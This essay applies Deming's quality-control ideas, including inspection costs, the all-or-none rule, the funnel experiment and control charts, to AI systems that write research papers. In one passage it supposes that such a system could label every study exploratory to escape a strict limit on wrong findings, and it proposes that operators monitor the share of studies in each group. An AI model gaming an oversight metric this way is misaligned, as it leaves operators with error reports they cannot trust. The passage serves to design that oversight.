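Sidney Winter, an economist writing in the same collection, doubts that discipline and creativity conflict. He thinks that practising the same movements over and over makes musicians' and gymnasts' best performances possible. David Brunner and Bradley Staats go further and argue that a tightly controlled process is the best place to experiment. The effect of a change is easier to see when little else varies. Toyota experiments in this way when it deliberately shrinks its stocks of part-finished goods to find the weak points in its supply chain.

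The same holds for a research system. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new prompt raises the average rating by half a point. With a standard deviation of 1.75, the operator needs about 190 papers per prompt for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If more consistent reviewing and fewer careless errors reduced the standard deviation to 1, about 63 per prompt would be enough.

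Designers of quality systems for laboratories have tried to leave room for ideas. The EQIPD system sets expectations but lets researchers decide how to meet them. Sohns and Kleymann-Hilmes recommend standardising as little as possible and keeping written methods brief, to avoid obstructing creativity or chance discoveries like penicillin. *Benefits and approaches of a quality management system in biomedical research laboratories* says that breakthrough ideas don't usually come from a quality system, but that carrying them out can benefit from one. These aims are reasonable, but none of the three sources includes a measurement of creativity afterwards.

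Their position amounts to holding error rates steady while topics and ideas vary. Benner and Tushman would put process control in some units and exploration in others. An AI pipeline could instead separate them within each project, by standardising how it checks references and records results but not what it investigates. This seems right for errors of execution, since whether a citation is real doesn't depend on how daring the hypothesis is.

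### A bold claim

The rate of wrong conclusions is harder to hold steady, because a bold claim is valuable partly for being unlikely. Suppose a cautious system and a bold one each test 100 hypotheses. Half of the cautious system's hypotheses are true, but only one in ten of the bold system's are. Both use tests that detect 80 per cent of true effects and wrongly report an effect for 5 per cent of false hypotheses.

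| | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 50 | 10 |
| True effects reported | 40 | 8 |
| False effects reported | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of reported effects that are wrong | 6% | 36% |

The bold system's reported findings are wrong six times as often as the cautious system's, although its methods are no worse. If a cautious system became bolder, a chart of wrong findings would signal. The operator might then restore the old rate by steering the system back to safe questions, even though eight surprising discoveries could easily be worth more than forty predictable ones.

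The operator could instead demand stronger evidence. Tightening the test so that only 0.6 per cent of false effects passed would cut the bold system's share of wrong findings to 6 per cent, but each experiment would need about two-thirds more data to keep the same chance of detecting a true effect. So the defenders' reply still holds for claims that can be tested with this extra data.

Where that trade-off is unacceptable, the operator can set different limits for different kinds of claim. EQIPD requires investigators to declare in advance whether a study is meant to support a formal knowledge claim. A research system could do the same, with a strict limit on wrong findings for studies that make such a claim and a looser one for exploratory work. Because the declaration comes before the results, the system can't relabel a failed claim as exploration. It could still label everything exploratory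 from the start, so the operator would have to monitor the share of studies in each group.

A bold paper can also state the probability that its claim is true. If the bold system gave each finding a 64 per cent probability, and about 64 per cent of them held up, the wrong ones would not be defects. The quality characteristic would be the gap between the stated probabilities and the share of findings that held up, which doesn't penalise a system for attempting hard questions.

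When someone will act on a claim and a mistake would do severe harm, the claim's probability of being true needs to be high as well as accurately stated. A finding with a 64 per cent chance of being true may be worth publishing as a lead for other researchers, but if the finding is that a new model is safe to release, that probability is a reason not to release it.

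## Deming's argument against relying on inspection

An operator who needs reliable papers can check every one and throw out the bad ones, or change the system so that it writes fewer bad ones. W. Edwards Deming, who began teaching statistical methods to Japanese manufacturers in 1950, argued for the second approach. His book *Out of the Crisis* (1986) sets out 14 points for managers. The third, which Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* reproduces, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Deming added that managers should build quality into the product so that they no longer need mass inspection.

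### Why inspection disappoints

An item is already good or bad by the time an inspector sees it. In *Inspection is too late*, John Hunter notes that Deming credited this idea to Harold Dodge, who said that you cannot inspect quality into a product. The 39 FARS papers that reviewers flagged had already cost about $44,000 to produce.

This premise is weaker for a paper than for a shaft. If a reviewer notices a missing comparison, an AI system may be able to add it for much less than a new paper would cost. But no revision can fix a study whose design cannot answer its question.

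Inspection is also expensive, because the manufacturer pays to make the bad item, find it, and then repair or replace it. Deming caricatured the practice as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape."

Inspectors also miss defects, and adding more inspectors may not help. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012) explains that Deming thought inspection ineffective partly because inspecting the same product several times dilutes responsibility. Two reviewers who work independently and each catch 70 per cent of flaws will together catch 91 per cent. If each relies on the other and catches only 45 per cent, together they will catch about 70 per cent, no more than one careful reviewer.

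Removing bad items leaves their cause in place. An inspector could delete all 42 invented references that the ScientistOne audit found in DeepScientist's papers, but the next batch of papers would contain more, because the system would still be writing references from the model's memory.

In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) blamed the system for 85 per cent of trouble and special causes for 15 per cent. He changed the split to 94 and 6 per cent in *Out of the Crisis*, as quoted by the Deming Institute. Both were estimates from his own experience. He also described a trucking company that had 7,911 cases of shortage and damage in one terminal in 1974. When he asked a manager how much of the company's losses were the drivers' fault, the manager answered "All of it", which Deming took as a guarantee that the losses would continue.

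The argument about blame is simpler for an AI pipeline because there are no workers to blame. Its developers chose the model, the prompts and the tools, so they are responsible for fixing nearly every recurring fault.

### The exceptions

Deming accepted inspection where nobody knew how to build quality into the process. Baudin reports that Deming's main example was integrated circuits, which manufacturers still had to test and sort in 2012. Deming also accepted it for calculations and other paperwork in a bank, where he considered mistakes inevitable but intolerable. Curious Cat adds that he accepted inspecting every item in extreme situations, such as when safety is at stake.

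AI research currently resembles the manufacture of integrated circuits, in that some defects cannot yet be prevented. Developers can prevent some errors, such as invented references, but nobody knows how to build a system that never draws a wrong conclusion from an experiment. CHANCE's *Re-Reading Deming’s 14 Points in the Era of Data Science* notes that Deming developed his points largely for the mass manufacture of standardised products, and recasts them as questions whose answers depend on the setting.

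Baudin criticises Deming for treating inspection and testing alike. Human inspectors get tired and make mistakes, but well-calibrated test equipment gives consistent results. In research, a reference lookup or a proof checker such as Lean is the equivalent of test equipment. Deming's complaints about cost and missed defects apply less to these than to human reviewers, although an automatic check can only find the faults its designers thought of.

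### The all-or-none rule

Deming also gave a rule for deciding when inspection pays. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it for a factory that buys parts and builds them into a product. Let *p* be the share of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of checking one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets through. If the factory checks a fraction *f* of the parts, the average cost per part is

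f k₁ + (1 − f) p k₂ = p k₂ + f (k₁ − p k₂)

The factory has to replace a defective part whether it finds it early or late, so the replacement cost does not affect the choice. If k₁ is greater than pk₂, every extra check raises the total cost, and the factory should check nothing. If k₁ is less than pk₂, every extra check lowers the total cost, and the factory should check everything. The break-even point is p = k₁/k₂.

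*Out of the Crisis* describes a television manufacturer that paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set containing a bad one. Testing would therefore break even at a defect rate of 1 per cent, but only 0.015 per cent of the circuits were defective. The company tested every circuit, wasting about $0.296 on each, or $17.76 on a television with 60 circuits. The book also describes a department store that paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every one.

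If 27.9 per cent of research papers are flawed and a check catches every flaw, checking every paper is worthwhile once a missed flaw costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a check (1/0.279). If a check catches only half the flaws, the threshold doubles to about 7.2 times, because each check prevents half as much damage.

The 27.9 per cent for FARS already excludes any flaws that reviewers missed. If every flaw they flagged was real, the break-even cost for that kind of review is 3.6 checks, however many they missed.

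If a check costs $200, checking every paper saves money when a missed flaw costs more than about $720. A follow-up FARS project costs about $1,120, so checking a paper before building on it is worthwhile. But if only one paper in ten leads to a follow-up, a missed flaw wastes $112 on average, and checking every paper when it appears would lose money. The operator could avoid most of the checks by waiting until someone wants to use a paper.

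### Where research strains the rule

The rule requires a known defect rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the FARS flag rate runs from about 20 to 35 per cent. Checking therefore breaks even when a missed flaw costs somewhere between 2.8 and 4.9 times as much as a check. This uncertainty rarely matters, because the cost of a missed flaw varies far more, from nothing for a paper nobody reads to an enormous sum for a false assurance that a model is safe.

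That cost is also harder to measure than it was for the television manufacturer. SPC for Excel lists the assumption that a defective part always makes the finished product fail its test, so the manufacturer finds the fault and knows what the repair costs. A wrong research result can be used in later work without causing any visible failure. Another assumption is that replacement parts are available. An operator who rejects a paper can get another paper, but it may not answer the same question.

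Deming's rule also requires a stable process. Suppose a missed flaw costs ten times as much as a check, so the break-even flaw rate is 10 per cent. If 19 equal batches of papers have a 3 per cent flaw rate and one has 45 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, which suggests checking nothing. But in the bad batch, leaving a paper unchecked costs on average 4.5 times as much as checking it, so the operator should check every paper in that batch. "No inspection" in Deming's rule therefore still means inspecting enough to know that the process is in control.

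Papadakis (1985), who supervised inspection technology in manufacturing, stresses the same condition. He analysed several cases in which checking every item had saved money, as the rule predicted. Deming hoped manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop checking every item. In several of Papadakis's examples, they had not managed this over a long period and had to keep checking indefinitely.

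The check must also be accurate. Deming, like Eisenhart, thought that measurement must be in statistical control, and he wrote that unreliable inspection causes strife. Research reviewers disagree too much to meet this standard, and a wrong flag can make the operator discard a sound paper.

### Zero out of 52

In 2011 the statisticians S. Stanley Young and Alan Karr applied Deming's argument to observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. According to NISS's *In article in Significance Magazine, Young and Karr Propose Ways to Improve*, a summary from the institute where both men worked, they compared journal peer review to the end-of-line inspection that modern industry had abandoned. They blamed the managers, meaning funders and journals, and saw individual researchers as workers responding rationally to incentives.

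Their main evidence was 12 articles reporting randomised trials, which together tested 52 claims from observational studies. In a later account, Young, also from NISS, reports that no trial confirmed a claim in the direction the observational study had found. In five cases the trial found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. If the treatments had no effect, chance would produce about 1.3 such reversals on average.

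If the 52 results were independent, confirming none of them would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true confirmation rate below 5.6 per cent. But most of the trials tested several treatments on overlapping groups of patients, such as vitamin D and calcium separately and together. If the claims in each article tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence would amount to 12 independent results, and the limit would rise to 22 per cent.

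Both limits apply only to claims like these 52. People pay for a large trial when a claim is important or disputed, so the tested claims are not a random sample of the observational literature. Untested claims might be more or less reliable. A trial can also fail to confirm a true effect because it was too small or used a different dose or different patients.

Young and Karr called the process out of control, but the figures do not show that in Shewhart's sense. A low success rate is evidence of poor capability, and even a process whose claims failed every time would give a flat chart. To show instability, Young and Karr would have needed to order the claims by date and find more variation than common causes produce.

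At least some of the failures probably had lasting causes. Women who chose hormone replacement therapy after the menopause tended to be more health-conscious than those who did not, so most observational studies found benefits that a large trial later failed to confirm. Searching the data for patterns and publishing mainly positive results are also lasting features of the research system. In Deming's terms these are common causes, which only managers can remove, so Young and Karr's remedy fits their evidence better than their diagnosis does.

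The statistician Cook describes on his blog how the proposal would work. One group would clean the data and divide it into two parts, and another would analyse the first part and write the paper. The journal would accept or reject the paper without knowing the result on the second part, then publish that result as an addendum. The addendum would probably embarrass authors who had tried dozens of models until one gave a striking result.

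Some of Cook's readers objected that this would halve the sample. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect would have only about a 51 per cent chance with half the data. Cook replied that the loss is worth accepting if researchers are overfitting their data or testing many hypotheses. He added that a claim supported by both halves could then be tested on all the data.

A harder objection to answer is that splitting the data cannot correct a bias present in both halves. Health-conscious women would be over-represented among the hormone users in each half, so the false benefit would appear twice. An AI pipeline could easily expose overfitting by withholding data from its agents, but it would need questions with known answers to reveal this kind of bias.

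### Gelman's version

In 2017, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed in *“Quality control” (rather than “hypothesis testing” or “inference” or “discovery”)* that each paper be treated as one output of a process, rather than as a discovery that later studies confirm or refute. Researchers would look at a sequence of results, or preferably of data, and work on better measurement. In the comments, he agreed that "quality improvement" was a better name, because the aim is to reduce variation as well as measure error rates.

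His main complaint is that selecting results for publication favours noisy studies. Suppose the true size of an effect is 1, and journals prefer to publish estimates above 3. A careful study with a standard error of 0.5 has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of producing such an estimate, while a sloppy one with a standard error of 2 has a 16 per cent chance. People who pick the most striking papers from an AI system will tend to choose its noisiest experiments for the same reason.

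In a comment on Gelman's post, Tom Passin, who had designed components for nuclear reactors, described a defect that inspection cannot find. Suppose a forbidden lubricant gets into steel pipe during manufacture and will make it crack after years of use. Once someone has cleaned the pipe, no test reveals the lubricant. An engineer therefore has to reject any pipe whose manufacturing certificate is missing, even if the pipe looks perfect. Similarly, a table of results does not show whether the system ran an experiment once or forty times before reporting it, so a reader needs the log of every run.

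Gelman argues for changing how people think about research but gives no data on whether the change would work. His argument is also easy to take too far. He wants to reduce variation in measurement, not in the ideas that researchers test.

### The funnel experiment

Deming used a funnel demonstration to show how reacting to noise makes a process worse. In the Deming Institute's description, someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper and tries to make them stop as close as possible to a target. The marbles scatter around the target even if the funnel points straight at it.

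Pyzdek's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* lists four rules for aiming the funnel. The best rule for a stable process is to leave the funnel alone. Under the second rule, the operator corrects after every drop, so if a marble stops 3 centimetres to the right of the target, the operator moves the funnel 3 centimetres to the left from its current position.

To see the effect, let eₖ be the random error of drop *k*, with variance σ². If the funnel starts on target, the first marble lands at e₁ and the operator moves the funnel to −e₁. The second lands at e₂ − e₁. Moving the funnel back by that distance puts it at −e₂, so the third lands at e₃ − e₂. From the second drop onwards, each position is the difference between two independent errors, and its variance is

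σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The spread is therefore 41 per cent wider than if the operator had done nothing. If the user's limits were three standard deviations from the target, about one marble in 29 would fall outside them, instead of one in 370.

Under the third rule, the operator measures each correction from the target instead of from the funnel's last position, and the marbles land on alternating sides of the target, increasingly far from it. Under the fourth, the operator places the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. The errors accumulate, and after 25 drops the marble is typically about five standard deviations from the target. A research system that used its latest paper as the template for the next could drift in the same way.

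Factories make this mistake too. SPC for Excel's *Variation and the Funnel Experiment* describes a plant that measured its resin's moisture every hour and commonly turned up the dryer if the resin was too wet.

The demonstration depends on the funnel pointing at the target. If it is off target by a distance *D*, leaving it alone gives an average squared error of σ² + D², while correcting after every drop gives 2σ², so constant correction is better whenever *D* is greater than σ. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, J. F. MacGregor (1990) argued that adjustment rarely does harm in industries with continuous processes, where active control had given excellent results for decades.

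Someone who suspects that the funnel is off target can do better than either rule. *Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends dropping several marbles without moving the funnel, then correcting once by their average error. After ten drops, that average has variance σ²/10, so later marbles have an average squared error of 1.1σ² instead of 2σ².

### Editing the prompt after a bad paper

An operator of an AI research system can adjust it with almost no effort by editing a prompt. Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper exaggerates its results, and the operator tells the system to be more cautious. If the exaggeration was ordinary variation, the next papers will probably understate their results, and the operator will edit the prompt again.

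The variance need not exactly double, because editing a prompt does not shift it by a measured distance, as moving a funnel does. But editing after every flagged paper would also make it almost impossible to learn anything. At FARS's flag rate and pace, the operator would change the prompt about every nine hours, or 46 times in a run of 166 papers, so each version would produce fewer than four papers on average.

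The edits would also seem to work. The next paper still has a 72 per cent chance of being clean if an edit has no effect, and a 60 per cent chance even if the edit raises the flag rate to 40 per cent. An operator who judges each edit by the following paper will therefore approve most of the harmful ones.

A proper test assigns topics at random to the old and new prompts and compares the results. The operator would need about 460 papers under each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the flag rate from 27.9 to 20 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That would take FARS more than three months. Running both prompts on the same topics, or measuring a narrower fault that the edit is meant to fix, could reduce the number of papers needed.

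When a stable system produces a bad paper, the operator should correct or withdraw the paper and leave the prompt alone. But Deming didn't want managers to accept the remaining variation. The operator should save the bad papers, look for faults they share, and test a change to the system that might prevent those faults. If half of the bad papers used the same faulty evaluation script, for example, repairing the script would be better than adding another warning to the prompt.

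### How to respond to a signal

A signal on the chart calls for a different response. *Out of the Crisis by Edwards Deming* (2019), a reader's notes on the book, gives Deming's advice to search for a special cause at once, before the trail grows cold. He also wanted people to fix the rules for a signal in advance, since anyone looking at a finished chart can find a pattern in it. For an AI research system, the search might go as follows:

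1. Check the data, and send out old papers for a second review to see whether the reviewers have changed.
2. Hold back the papers written since the change probably began, which a CUSUM can roughly date.
3. Compare that date with the log of changes to the model, prompts, tools and topics.
4. Restore the earlier configuration and run a set of the same tasks under both. One rerun proves little, because even an unchanged system writes a different paper each time.
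5. Repair the fault and restart the chart, with the CUSUM at half its threshold in case the repair has failed.

If the signal shows an improvement, the operator should look for the cause in the same way and try to keep that cause in place. Some causes will be outside the operator's control, such as a provider's unannounced change to its model, and the operator may then have to change providers or collect a new baseline.

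Finding and removing a harmful special cause only returns the system to its previous performance, which Deming insisted was not improvement. If 27.9 per cent of papers had flags before the fault, about 27.9 per cent will have them after the repair.

### What inspection is still for

Control charts still require inspection, because an operator cannot draw one without checking some papers. Hunter says inspection is useful for showing when a process has gone out of control and whether an attempt to improve it has succeeded. Baudin says that car manufacturers kept inspecting after they took up Deming's third point in the 1980s, mainly to control the process and learn from it rather than to filter out bad units.

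A random sample is enough for this purpose, and the operator can choose its size based on how quickly the chart needs to detect a change. The all-or-none rule doesn't forbid such a sample, because it compares only the costs of catching and missing individual defects. It doesn't account for what the checks reveal about papers the system has yet to write, which Deming called an analytic question.

Inspection is also necessary for any result whose failure would do serious harm. If a missed error would cost as much as a million checks, checking every such result is worthwhile even at an error rate of one in 100,000. The operator should keep these checks off the main chart because the papers checked this way are not a random sample.

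The protection that checks provide still depends on the process that produces the claims. Suppose 27.9 per cent of a system's safety claims are wrong, and a very good check catches 95 per cent of the wrong ones and passes all the right ones. About 1.9 per cent of the claims that pass, or one in 53, will be wrong. If the developers first improve the system until only 5 per cent of its claims are wrong, the same check will let through one wrong claim in about 380.
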